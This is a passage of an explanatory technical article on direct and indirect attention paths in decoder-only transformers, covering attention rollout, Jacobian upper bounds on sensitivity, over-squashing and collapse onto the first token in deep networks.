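# How information from early tokens reaches later ones in decoder-only transformers: direct attention and indirect paths

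## Direct and indirect paths between tokens

A decoder-only transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes a text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. To predict well, it has to move information from early tokens to the end of the text. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because its subject is "key", but the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "cabinets". Information about "key" can get there by a direct path, in one step, if "cabinets" attends to "key". It can also take an indirect path through a token in between. The second "the" can take up some information about "key" in an early layer, and "cabinets" can attend to that "the" in a later layer.

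The balance between direct and indirect paths bears on why models make poor use of some parts of a long text and whether a plot of attention weights shows what a prediction depends on.

### What the network computes

Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. A stack of layers then updates the vectors at all positions. The Gaperon model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

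A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block is a small network that processes the vector at each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same point in a proposition stating that the parts of a transformer have no channel between layers and positions other than the residual stream.

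The attention block computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The score of a source token s for a destination token t is the dot product of t's query and s's key, divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σ exp(score(t, j)), with the sum over all j ≤ t

The weights at t are all positive and sum to 1. The block multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, applies one more learned matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream at t. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full. Each layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices and weights.

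The condition j ≤ t in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole input. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at that position by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The final vectors at the other positions do not affect this prediction, but the vectors from earlier layers at those positions do, because the last token attended to them. Anything in the text that affects the next token must therefore do so through the last token's final vector, which is why *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on that vector.

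### Paths through layers and positions

The model can be drawn as a grid with one node for each (layer, position) pair, where layer 0 holds the embeddings. An edge runs from position j in one layer to position i in the next whenever j ≤ i. The edge represents attention when j < i, and the residual stream plus the token's attention to itself when j = i. A path from source s to destination t starts at (0, s), takes one edge per layer and ends at (L, t), where L is the number of layers.

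On a direct path, information stays at token s until attention in some layer moves it to token t, and then stays there. The move can happen in any layer, so a model with L layers has L direct paths from s to t if heads are averaged. Attention in layer 1 moves the embedding of s, but in layer 20 it moves a vector to which the previous 19 layers have added context, so a direct path can carry more than the word itself.

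An indirect path passes through at least one relay token between s and t. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of all indirect paths between two tokens their runway. Elhage and colleagues use "direct path" differently, for the route from a token's own embedding straight to the output, with no attention.

Lee and Clark distinguish direct from indirect paths by how a model can control them. The weight a(t, s) depends on the query at t and the key at s, so a model can learn to make it large or small for that pair. No comparable weight exists for the content of s already in a relay token m, because when t attends to m, it draws on a vector that mixes the content of m and s. The relay token has its own weight on s, but softmax never produces an exact zero, so some trace of s enters every later token.

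However, a positive weight can be too small to have any noticeable effect, so the argument establishes that a leak exists but not how large it is. The lack of control is also only partial. As Elhage and colleagues stress, each head reads only part of the vector it attends to, and different layers can write to different parts. A head at t can therefore ignore the content of s inside m if training has kept that content separate from what the head needs.

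The number of paths is easy to work out. A path consists of L steps forward, some of length zero, whose lengths add up to t − s. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient

C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1).

The last token has exactly one path to itself, which stays in place in every layer. For a model with 28 layers, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives 28 paths to the last token from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. All 28 paths from the previous token are direct, since no token lies in between. Of the paths from 100 positions back, 28 are direct, 37,422 go through exactly one relay token, and the rest go through two or more.

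These figures count paths regardless of weight. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its edges, and most of the 3 × 10²⁷ paths have very little weight. A typical path changes position in about 22 of the 28 layers, and each change multiplies its weight by an attention weight that is usually far below 1. If the weights of the edges into every node add up to 1, the weights of all paths into t from all sources also add up to 1, however many paths there are. Having more paths can therefore only give an early token a larger share of that total. A single direct path with a high attention weight may still outweigh all of the token's indirect paths combined.

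### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model has two layers with uniform attention. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives 1/2 of its attention to each of tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the three. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that uniform attention is a reasonable approximation of a network before training, because with random parameters the attention scores are close to zero on average, and softmax then spreads attention evenly.

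The edges also have to account for what the residual stream already held. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine both in one matrix per layer:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here A contains the attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector where it is. The mixing coefficient λ is the share of the layer's update that comes from attention. With λ = 1/2, both layers of the example have these edge weights:

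| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to token 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| to token 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The 2/3 in the bottom row, for instance, consists of 1/2 from the residual stream and 1/2 × 1/3 from the attention that token 3 gives itself. The formula for the number of paths gives C(3, 1) = 3 paths from token 1 to token 3:

| Path | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product |
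|---|---|---|---|
| direct, move in layer 1 | 1/6 (token 1 to 3) | 2/3 (stays at 3) | 8/72 |
| direct, move in layer 2 | 1 (stays at 1) | 1/6 (token 1 to 3) | 12/72 |
| indirect, through token 2 | 1/4 (token 1 to 2) | 1/6 (token 2 to 3) | 3/72 |

The total weight from token 1 to token 3 is 23/72, of which 20/72 is direct and 3/72 passes through token 2. This total is the bottom-left entry of the squared matrix. The other entries in the bottom row are 17/72 for token 2 and 32/72 for token 3 itself, so the row sums to 1.

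Token 3 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2 in both layers, but token 1 ends up with more weight in token 3's final vector. In layer 2, 12/72 of token 3's vector comes from the position of token 2. A quarter of that, 3/72, is content that token 2 took from token 1 in layer 1, so it counts toward token 1's weight instead of token 2's. Token 3's attention weights do not determine how the content at token 2's position is split between the two tokens.

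The result depends heavily on λ. Each attention step contributes a factor of λ, and an indirect path needs at least two steps while a direct path needs only one. For general λ, the direct paths in the example have a total weight of (2λ/3)(1 − λ/3), and the indirect path has a weight of λ²/6. If λ is 1, so that the residual stream contributes nothing, the indirect path supplies 27 percent of token 1's total. It supplies 13 percent at λ = 1/2 and only 2.5 percent at λ = 0.1. The value 1/2 is a convention. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ in trained models from the sizes of the residual stream and the attention output, and found that it varies from layer to layer.

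With two layers and three tokens, there is only one indirect path. Deeper models and longer texts have many, and although each contributes only a small product, together they can contribute more than the direct paths.

### Three meanings of influence

Researchers use "influence" for three quantities: the summed weight of paths, the sensitivity to a small change, and the effect of an intervention. Much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence comes from treating them as the same.

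The 23/72 in the example is a summed path weight, usually called attention rollout. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because attention weights in the upper layers are hard to interpret. The vector at each position in those layers is a blend of many tokens, so a high weight on the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word matters. Rollout treats each edge weight as the proportion of information that passes along the edge, multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up all the paths. In practice, multiplying the layers' matrices gives this sum. The convention λ = 1/2 also comes from this paper. A layer adds the attention output to its input, which corresponds to the matrix A + I, and Abnar and Zuidema halved this matrix so that its rows again sum to 1.

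Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with gradients improved less, from 0.46 for raw attention to 0.54 for rollout. On a pretrained DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13. None of these models had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder their method would favour the first tokens of a text, and advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

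By design, rollout also ignores the feed-forward blocks and the length of the vectors that attention moves, so it fully counts a high weight on a value vector close to zero, even though that vector contributes almost nothing. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although an early token can affect a later one by changing them. Chowdhury therefore separates a value pathway, which moves content, from a score pathway, which changes the attention weights.

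Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of the score pathway in a small model with two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. Heads in the second layer use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it and copy that token into the prediction. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, information about the first A is copied to B's position, where it helps the model predict "B" by changing how much attention B receives. In the same model, indirect paths that carry content through two heads in succession played no significant part. Path weights are more reliable in untrained networks, where Chowdhury calculates that the score pathway vanishes.

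Sensitivity measures how much the destination token's vector changes when the source token's vector changes very slightly. It is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the destination vector with respect to the source vector. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph* (Lee, 2025) explains how sensitivity is used to study over-squashing, the loss of sensitivity to some inputs when much information must pass into one vector of fixed size. A Jacobian close to zero indicates over-squashing. Unlike rollout, an exact Jacobian accounts for the feed-forward blocks and for changes in attention weights, although upper bounds on it are usually sums over paths, much like rollout. Sensitivity describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. The gradient can be almost zero because the output has levelled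 off, even though removing the token would change the prediction.

In an intervention, the experimenter makes a large change, such as deleting or replacing a token or overwriting a vector inside the network, then runs the model again and compares the predictions. This comes closest to what most people mean by influence, but the result depends on the change chosen. Ferrando and colleagues note that blanked or noisy inputs can be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled part. Replacing a token also can't separate direct from indirect paths, because it alters everything the token sends along all of them at once. To separate them, the experimenter has to block particular attention links (attention knockout) or change what travels along one path while leaving the others alone.

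Gradients and interventions give similar estimates of influence when averaged over texts, but agree much less within single prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues computed the average influence of each position on the prediction in ten trained models, once from gradients and once by blanking out tokens. The two profiles differed by 0.06 on average, on a scale where 1 would mean that all influence had moved from one end of the text to the other. Within single prompts from the synthetic retrieval tasks of Jin and colleagues, a standard gradient score (the gradient multiplied by the input) had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with the effect of replacing tokens. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each text and keeps the effect of position. Gradient results are therefore more likely to hold under intervention when they concern early, middle or late positions than when they concern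 a particular word.

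## Upper bounds on how far one token can affect another

The exact Jacobian between two tokens applies only to one model and one text. To see what sensitivity depends on in general, researchers have proved upper bounds on it. For transformers, these bounds are a constant times the summed weight of all direct and indirect paths from source to destination. The method comes from work on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks.

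### Over-squashing in graph neural networks

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node of a graph and updates it in every layer using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. After K layers, a node's vector can depend on nodes up to K edges away. In many graphs the number of such nodes grows exponentially with K, but the vector that must hold their information stays the same size. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, called the resulting loss of information over-squashing. They compared it to the bottleneck in older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and had to store all of it in one vector. In those networks, the amount of information to store grows only linearly with the length of the text.

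Alon and Yahav demonstrated the effect on binary trees. Each leaf had a letter and a number, and the network had to output at the root the letter of the leaf whose number matched the root's. On trees of depth four, a graph convolutional network, which gives neighbours fixed weights, got only 70 percent of its training examples right. At depth five, none of the four architectures they tried could fit all the training data.

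Researchers disagree on how much over-squashing matters in practice. Alon and Yahav connected every pair of nodes in the last layer of existing models that predict properties of molecules, and the average error fell by 42 percent. *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) disputes its importance in graph networks, where methods that reduce over-squashing do not consistently improve accuracy.

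A transformer already has the connections that Alon and Yahav added. Every token can attend to every earlier one in every layer, so the source is never more than one step away, and transformers have no exact counterpart to the long-distance bottleneck in the trees. But the last token's fixed-size vector still has to hold everything the prediction needs from the text.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed the Jacobian as a formal measure of over-squashing. For a node i and a source node s that are r + 1 edges apart, they proved that

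|∂h_i / ∂x_s| ≤ (αβ)^(r+1) · (Â^(r+1))_is

Here x_s is the input at node s, h_i is the vector at node i after r + 1 layers, and α and β are the steepest slopes of the network's two learned functions. Â is the graph's adjacency matrix, scaled by the number of neighbours each node has. In a tree, only one path of this length leads from a leaf to the root. Each edge on it contributes a factor below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially with distance.

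This slightly changed the meaning of the term. Alon and Yahav were concerned with capacity, or how much information fits into a vector, whereas the Jacobian measures whether the vector responds to a source at all. A plain sum of a thousand vectors responds to each of them, but many other sets of a thousand vectors have the same sum. High sensitivity to a token therefore does not guarantee that later layers can tell what the token was.

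Later versions of the bound fit transformers more closely. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes how Black and colleagues (2023) extended the result to nodes at any distance, and extends it further to any two layers. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a bound by Di Giovanni and colleagues (2023) that replaces Â with c_r·I + c_a·Â. The first term represents what a node keeps of its own vector, which corresponds to a transformer's residual stream. The second represents what the node takes from its neighbours, which corresponds to the attention block.

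### From the chain rule to a product of matrices

The derivation for a transformer takes four steps. They are easiest to follow with one attention head per layer and no normalisation. A layer then computes

z_t = h_t + Σ a(t, j) W h_j, with the sum over all j ≤ t

h′_t = z_t + f(z_t)

where h_t is the vector at token t before the layer, h′_t is the vector after it, W combines the value matrix and the output matrix, and f is the feed-forward block.

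The first step applies the chain rule across layers. A change at source s alters the vectors at some positions in layer 1, which alter the vectors at some positions in layer 2, and so on up to the destination t. The Jacobian is therefore a sum over all choices of intermediate positions k₁, k₂, …, and each term is a product of one derivative per layer. The causal mask makes a term zero unless s ≤ k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ … ≤ t. The remaining terms correspond exactly to the paths counted in the previous section.

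In the second step, one limits the size of a single factor. If the attention weights stay fixed when the vectors change, the derivative of h′_t with respect to h_j is

(I + f′(z_t)) (δ_tj I + a(t, j) W)

where δ_tj is 1 if t and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Let σ be the steepest slope of f. The norm of this factor is then at most (1 + σ)(δ_tj + ‖W‖ a(t, j)), which in turn is at most C(δ_tj + a(t, j)) if C = (1 + σ) · max(1, ‖W‖). One takes the largest such C over all layers.

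The third step uses the facts that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The norm of the whole Jacobian is therefore at most C^L times the sum, over all paths, of the product of the factors δ + a along each path.

Finally, matrix multiplication computes exactly this kind of sum. With A_ℓ for the attention matrix of layer ℓ and I for the identity matrix over positions, the bound is

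‖∂h_t^(L) / ∂h_s^(0)‖ ≤ C^L [(I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_2)(I + A_1)]_ts

For the three tokens, two layers and uniform attention of the earlier example, both layers have the same matrix I + A:

| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to token 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| to token 2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| to token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

Squaring the matrix gives an entry of 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 4/3 × 1/3 = 23/18 from token 1 to token 3, so the sensitivity is at most 23/18 × C². Direct paths account for 20/18 of the entry, and the path through token 2 accounts for 3/18.

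Attention rollout gave 23/72 for the same pair, which is a quarter of 23/18, because I + A is exactly twice the rollout matrix for λ = 1/2. With L layers, the bound therefore equals rollout times (2C)^L. The derivation gives rollout a mathematical meaning as a limit on sensitivity, but the bound ranks the source tokens in the same order as rollout, so it adds no new information about which tokens matter.

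### Three versions for transformers

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved the first of the three versions of the bound. It limits how much the embedding of an input token can affect the final vector of the last token. They consider one head and leave out the value matrices, but keep the normalisation steps, which rescale vectors before each block and after the last layer. A constant β₁ stands for the scaling before attention, so an edge in their proof has the weight a/β₁ + δ. They conclude that sensitivity to a token depends on the attention weights and on the token's position, because early tokens have more paths to the end.

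Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, extended the bound to many heads and any destination token. The weight of an edge becomes the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus the residual term. In the printed theorem, the residual term is 1/H, where H is the number of heads, but the proof adds 1/H once per head, for a total of 1. Their analysis leaves out normalisation, and their constant includes the norms of the value and output matrices.

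Lee and Clark prove the most general version as regards tokens and layers. For a source in layer ℓ and a destination r layers later, the bound is

C^r [(I + A_(ℓ+r−1)) ⋯ (I + A_ℓ)]_ts

The proof adds one layer at a time. With no layers in between, the Jacobian is the identity if the source and destination are the same token and zero otherwise. Each layer takes what the destination already held and adds a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, which amounts to multiplying by another I + A. Because the attention matrix differs from layer to layer, the result is a product of different matrices rather than a power of one matrix, which was the result for fixed graphs.

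| | From | To | Weight of an edge | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbero and colleagues (2024) | input token | last token, final vector | a/β₁ + δ | constants |
| Barbero and colleagues (2025) | input token | any token, last layer | sum of a over heads + δ | left out |
| Lee and Clark | any token, any layer | any later token, any later layer | a + δ | absorbed into C |

Starting the bound in a middle layer is useful for studying relay tokens. One can bound how strongly a relay depends on the source up to some layer, and how strongly the destination depends on the relay from that layer on. Multiplying these two bounds at each position and summing over all positions gives the full bound. However, a bound that starts in a middle layer applies to everything the vector holds at that point, including information from earlier tokens.

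### The last layer as a gate

Lee and Clark use their bound to show how a destination token controls what reaches it. Let P be the product of the matrices of all layers except the last one. Multiplying by the last matrix separately gives

C^r [P(t, s) + Σ a(t, w) P(w, s)], with the sum over all w ≤ t

The first term is what the destination held before the last layer. In the sum, P(w, s) bounds how much of the source has accumulated at token w by any path, and a(t, w) is the destination's attention to w. Lee and Clark therefore describe the destination's attention as a gate that selects a mixture of what the earlier tokens have accumulated.

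In the example, the accumulated amounts of token 1 after the first layer are 2 at token 1, 1/2 at token 2 and 1/3 at token 3. Uniform attention in the last layer gives a total of 23/18 at token 3. If token 3 attended only to token 1, the total would be 42/18. If it attended only to token 2, the total would be 15/18, even though token 1 would get no attention in that layer. If it attended only to itself, the total would be 12/18. No attention pattern in the last layer can bring the total below 12/18, because the residual stream of token 3 already contains what it took from token 1 in the first layer.

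An experiment by Alon and Yahav indicates how much such a gate can achieve. Of their four architectures, the graph attention network and one with a learned filter fitted the training data on trees of depth four, while the two without such selection managed only depth three. Alon and Yahav attribute the difference to the last layer, where a root with attention can ignore the branch that does not contain the answer and so has to compress only half of the leaves into its vector. Since each further level doubles the number of leaves, compressing only half of them allows the tree to be one level deeper.

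Splitting off the last layer does not separate direct from indirect paths. The first term, P(t, s), contains paths of both kinds from the earlier layers. To get the direct part alone, one has to add up the L direct paths:

Σ over ℓ of [product of 1 + a(t, t) in the layers after ℓ] × a_ℓ(t, s) × [product of 1 + a(s, s) in the layers before ℓ]

In the example this comes to 1/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 20/18. Subtracting it from the full matrix entry leaves the indirect part.

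### What fixed attention weights leave out

In a real model, a(t, w) depends on the whole vector at w, including content w has absorbed from other tokens, so that content can raise or lower this attention weight. All three proofs exclude this effect by holding the attention weights fixed. The bounds alone therefore cannot settle whether attention responds to accumulated content, and Lee and Clark use a separate argument for their claim that redundant content can escape it.

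Barbero and colleagues (2024) say that they could have included the derivative of the softmax and left it out to keep the result simple. For a source token s before t, the complete derivative of the attention output at t is

a(t, s) [W + (v_s − o_t) gᵀ]

Here v_s is the source's value vector after the output matrix is applied, o_t is the weighted average of these vectors over all the tokens t attends to, and g is the derivative of the score with respect to the source's vector. The first term is the value pathway, and the second is the score pathway, which moves the output toward or away from v_s.

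Both terms contain the factor a(t, s), so if the query and value vectors have bounded length, the second term can raise the constant C but does not change the path weights. A similar term for the destination's own query is not proportional to any single attention weight, but it can be included in the residual part of the bound if the keys are also bounded. This supports the view of Barbero and colleagues that the assumption is a convenience and does not affect their two conclusions. However, the constant may be much larger, since it now includes the lengths of queries, keys and values.

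The formula also shows when the score pathway matters for small changes. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with weight a on the source and 1 − a on the other. Then v_s − o_t equals (1 − a) times the difference between the two value vectors, so the score term is proportional to a(1 − a). It is largest when the head splits its attention evenly and almost vanishes when one token gets nearly all the attention. Replacing a token can still completely redirect a sharply focused head, even when the Jacobian is very small.

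The treatment of normalisation is cruder. A normalisation step divides each vector by a measure of its own size, so the true scaling differs between tokens and layers and changes with the text. If the residual stream grows with depth, the same small change at a source token becomes a smaller part of the attention block's input, and the same attention weight passes on less of it. Barbero and colleagues (2024) use one scaling constant per layer, which doesn't account for differences between tokens. Lee and Clark only assume that the effect is bounded.

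### The size of the constant

The bounds include a factor of C for every layer, so they are far too loose to estimate sensitivity in a deep model. If the feed-forward block has a maximum slope of 1 and ‖W‖ is at most 1, then C is 2. Each row of I + A also sums to 2, so the bounds for all source tokens add up to 4^L, which is about 7 × 10¹⁶ for 28 layers.

The total grows faster with many heads, because each row then sums to H + 1. Barbero and colleagues (2025) list LLaMA 3.1 8B with 32 layers of 32 heads each. With C = 1, the smallest value the proof allows, the total for this model is 33³², or about 4 × 10⁴⁸. For the 405B model, with 126 layers of 128 heads, it is close to 10²⁶⁶.

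Barbero and colleagues infer from their bound that sensitivity depends on depth, number of heads and context length. They expect larger models and longer contexts to produce stronger attention sinks, which would limit that sensitivity. The bound does increase with depth and number of heads, but its total for a given destination token does not increase with context length, because attention weights sum to 1. A longer text divides the same total among more source tokens, although an early token then has more later tokens to affect. Sensitivity could stay the same even if the bound grows with model size, so the prediction needs evidence from trained models.

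Arroyo and colleagues use the path sum to compare sharp and diffuse attention. When attention is diffuse, many paths of similar weight connect each pair of tokens, and the model mixes the tokens' content, whereas with sharp attention a few paths carry almost all the weight. Sharper attention changes how the total is divided among paths but leaves the sum over all sources unchanged. Gating, which Arroyo and colleagues discuss as another remedy, reduces the total. If a gate multiplies the attention output by a factor g below 1, each row adds up to 1 + g instead of 2.

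### Why a high bound need not mean a strong influence

Within one model, the bounds for two source tokens share a constant that cancels when they are compared, so the bounds can still be ranked. But this ranks the tokens by their maximum possible influence, because the third step of the derivation adds up the norms of the paths, which discards their signs and directions.

The three-token example shows how much this can matter. Let each token's vector be a single number, leave out the feed-forward block, and let W be either 1 or −1. In both cases C is 1 and the bound is 23/18. With W = 1, every path has a positive effect and the true sensitivity is exactly 23/18. With W = −1, attention subtracts what it reads:

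| | W = 1 | W = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| direct, move in layer 1 | 8/18 | −4/18 |
| direct, move in layer 2 | 12/18 | 0 |
| indirect, through token 2 | 3/18 | 3/18 |
| total | 23/18 | −1/18 |

The two networks have identical attention weights, but the sensitivity is 23 times smaller in the second. In the first network, the indirect path supplies 13 percent of the total. In the second, it is three quarters as large as the direct effect and cancels most of it. Neither the bound nor the attention weights distinguish these cases.

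With longer vectors, an indirect path can also have no effect because the second head does not read the part of the relay token's vector that the first head wrote to. The product of their matrices is then zero, even if each matrix has a large norm. The bound replaces each matrix with its largest possible effect, and an indirect path goes through more matrices than a direct one, so this kind of overestimate grows with every relay.

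A single constant C further distorts the balance between direct and indirect paths when attention adds little to the residual stream, much as fixing λ at 1/2 does in rollout. If ‖W‖ is 0.1, the residual connection still requires a constant of at least 1, so the bound keeps the indirect path's share at 13 percent, while the tighter matrix I + 0.1·A gives 2.3 percent. A bound with separate coefficients for the residual stream and attention is therefore better for comparing paths. The graph bound by Di Giovanni and colleagues has separate coefficients, and the constant β₁ of Barbero and colleagues (2024) partly serves the same purpose.

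Lee and Clark draw on the bounds to suggest that tokens in the middle of a text may relay information between other tokens so often that their own content suffers. Middle tokens do lie between more pairs of other tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the token at position 500 lies between 249,500 pairs, and the token at position 10 between only 8,910. But the bound has no term for what a relay token loses by carrying other content.

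## Very deep stacks: collapse onto the first token and the effect of residual connections

The upper bounds on sensitivity grow with every layer, but they do not determine which source tokens gain influence as a network gets deeper. Without residual connections, the first token gains influence at the expense of all the others until, in the limit of infinite depth, the output depends only on the first token. Residual connections slow this collapse, and under one condition they stop it.

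### Attention as a random walk

The attention weights at each token sum to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk down through the network, starting at the destination token above the last layer. In each layer, the walk moves to one of the tokens that the current token attends to, with probability equal to the attention weight. The causal mask allows it only to stay in place or move to an earlier token. The probability that the walk ends at source s is the summed weight of all paths from s to the destination, which is attention rollout without the residual stream. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets it as the probability that the network selects s as context for the destination.

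The first token attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches it stays there. In the earlier example with three tokens and uniform attention, a walk from token 3 has a 1/3 probability of being at token 1 after one layer, 11/18 after two and 99.8 percent after ten.

### Collapse without residual connections

Wu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any text and with attention that depends on content. Their network has one head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward blocks or positional encodings. They assume that the norms of the query and key matrices stay below some limit in all layers, and that the norms of the products of the value matrices do too. The first token's share of every destination token then tends to 1, and the share of any later source token j is at most

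C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where t is the number of layers after the first, and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The assumptions keep all scores within a fixed range, so softmax gives every permitted link an attention weight of at least the constant ε in every layer. To end at token j, the walk has to avoid the j − 1 tokens before j in every layer, because it cannot return from them to j. In each layer it moves to one of them with a probability of at least (j − 1)ε, so the chance of having avoided them is multiplied by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε per layer.

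Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to softmax, which cannot remove a link completely. They cite earlier experiments in which replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that can output exactly zero, weakened attention sinks. But a counterexample by Herasimchyk and colleagues shows that positive weights alone do not guarantee collapse. If token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 1/4 in the first layer, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, every weight is positive, yet token 2 keeps at least about 58 percent of its own content at any depth. Keeping the weights above a fixed minimum rules out such cases.

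Other masks change where the walk ends or how fast it gets there. If all tokens can attend to the first K tokens, the whole share ends up divided among those K tokens. A sliding window only slows the collapse.

After collapse, the first token's content may have arrived mostly by direct paths or mostly by indirect ones, so the first token's dominance alone is not evidence that indirect paths dominate. If attention is the same in every layer, the direct fraction of the first token's share approaches a(t, 1) / (1 − a(t, t)) as depth grows. This is the probability that the walk's first move away from the destination t goes straight to token 1. With uniform attention over 256 tokens, it is 1/255, so indirect paths supply 99.6 percent of the first token's share. If the last token instead gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, as it might to an attention sink, and 10 percent to itself,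 direct paths supply 89 percent.

### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

Most models also have a positional encoding, which makes attention depend on the order of the tokens or the distance between them. The simplest to analyze here is a decay mask, as in ALiBi, which subtracts a constant m from the attention score for each token of distance. In a single layer, the attention weight then falls roughly as e^(−md) with the distance d.

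Adding layers works against this decay. The steps of every path from source to destination add up to the same distance, so every path incurs the same penalty, whether it goes directly or through ten relay tokens. But distant tokens have more paths. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues find that the share of a token at distance d after L layers is the number of paths times the penalty:

C(d + L − 1, L − 1) · e^(−md)

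This expression is largest at a distance of about (L − 1)/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.223, the value in their experiments, each additional layer moves the peak four tokens further back, so in a 32-layer network the peak is 124 tokens back. In a text shorter than that, the first token would have the largest share. The constant factors depend on content and can compound from layer to layer, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact position of the peak.

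Rotary encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest-rotating dimensions, because earlier work found that language models mainly use these. They also assume that the angle between query and key is small before rotation and that the text is short enough to keep the rotation below half a turn. The attention weight then falls roughly as e^(−cd²θ²), where c is a constant, d is the distance between the tokens and θ is about 1/10,000 radian per token. For two tokens 1,000 positions apart, d²θ² is 0.01, so the distance barely reduces the attention weight in a single layer. As with the decay mask, more layers shift the peak toward the beginning of the text.

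### Experiments with small networks

To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task. Each input contained eight labeled items and then a query item, and the network had to output the label of an item from the same class as the query. In training, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, they put the same item at two positions, with the correct label at only one of them, and measured how much accuracy changed when they swapped the two.

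Without residual connections, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, whichever encoding they used. The decay mask reduced this preference more than rotary encoding did, as the theory predicts. With residual connections, the preference no longer grew steadily with depth, and whether it rose or fell depended on the encoding and the number of layers. However, in a second version of the task, where the items came from a fixed vocabulary whose vectors shared a common component, the preference grew with depth even with residual connections.

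A trained network's preference for some positions may come from its data as well as its architecture. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with residual connections on sequences in which the correct item was always first or last. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the networks learned to favour only the first position. With rotary or sinusoidal encoding, they learned to favour both ends, and retrieval was worst in the middle. The accuracy gaps in these experiments therefore cannot be interpreted as path weights.

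### The residual stream and the total amount of mixing

Large trained models do not collapse onto the first token. In the models that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured, including versions of BLOOM and MPT, recent tokens kept a substantial influence. Wu and colleagues had left the role of residual connections open. Herasimchyk and colleagues address it with the matrix from the three-token example, R = (1 − λ)I + λA, where λ can now differ between layers.

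In terms of the random walk, each layer now begins with the toss of a biased coin. With probability λ the walk takes a step according to the attention weights, and otherwise it stays where it is. The sum of λ over all layers is the expected number of attention steps, and it decides the outcome:

- If the sum is infinite, the first token's share tends to 1 for every destination. The share of any later source token j is at most exp(−(j − 1)ε Σλ).
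- If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own content, at least the product of 1 − (1 − ε)λ over all layers.

The theorem assumes the same limits on queries and keys as Wu and colleagues. It also assumes that the value matrices do not enlarge the vectors too much in total and that positional encodings change the scores by a limited amount. A decay mask on a text of fixed length meets the last condition, so it cannot prevent the collapse either.

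The three-token example with uniform attention shows both outcomes. The table gives token 1's share of token 3's final vector for different values of λ:

| λ in successive layers | Sum of λ | 2 layers | 10 layers | 28 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
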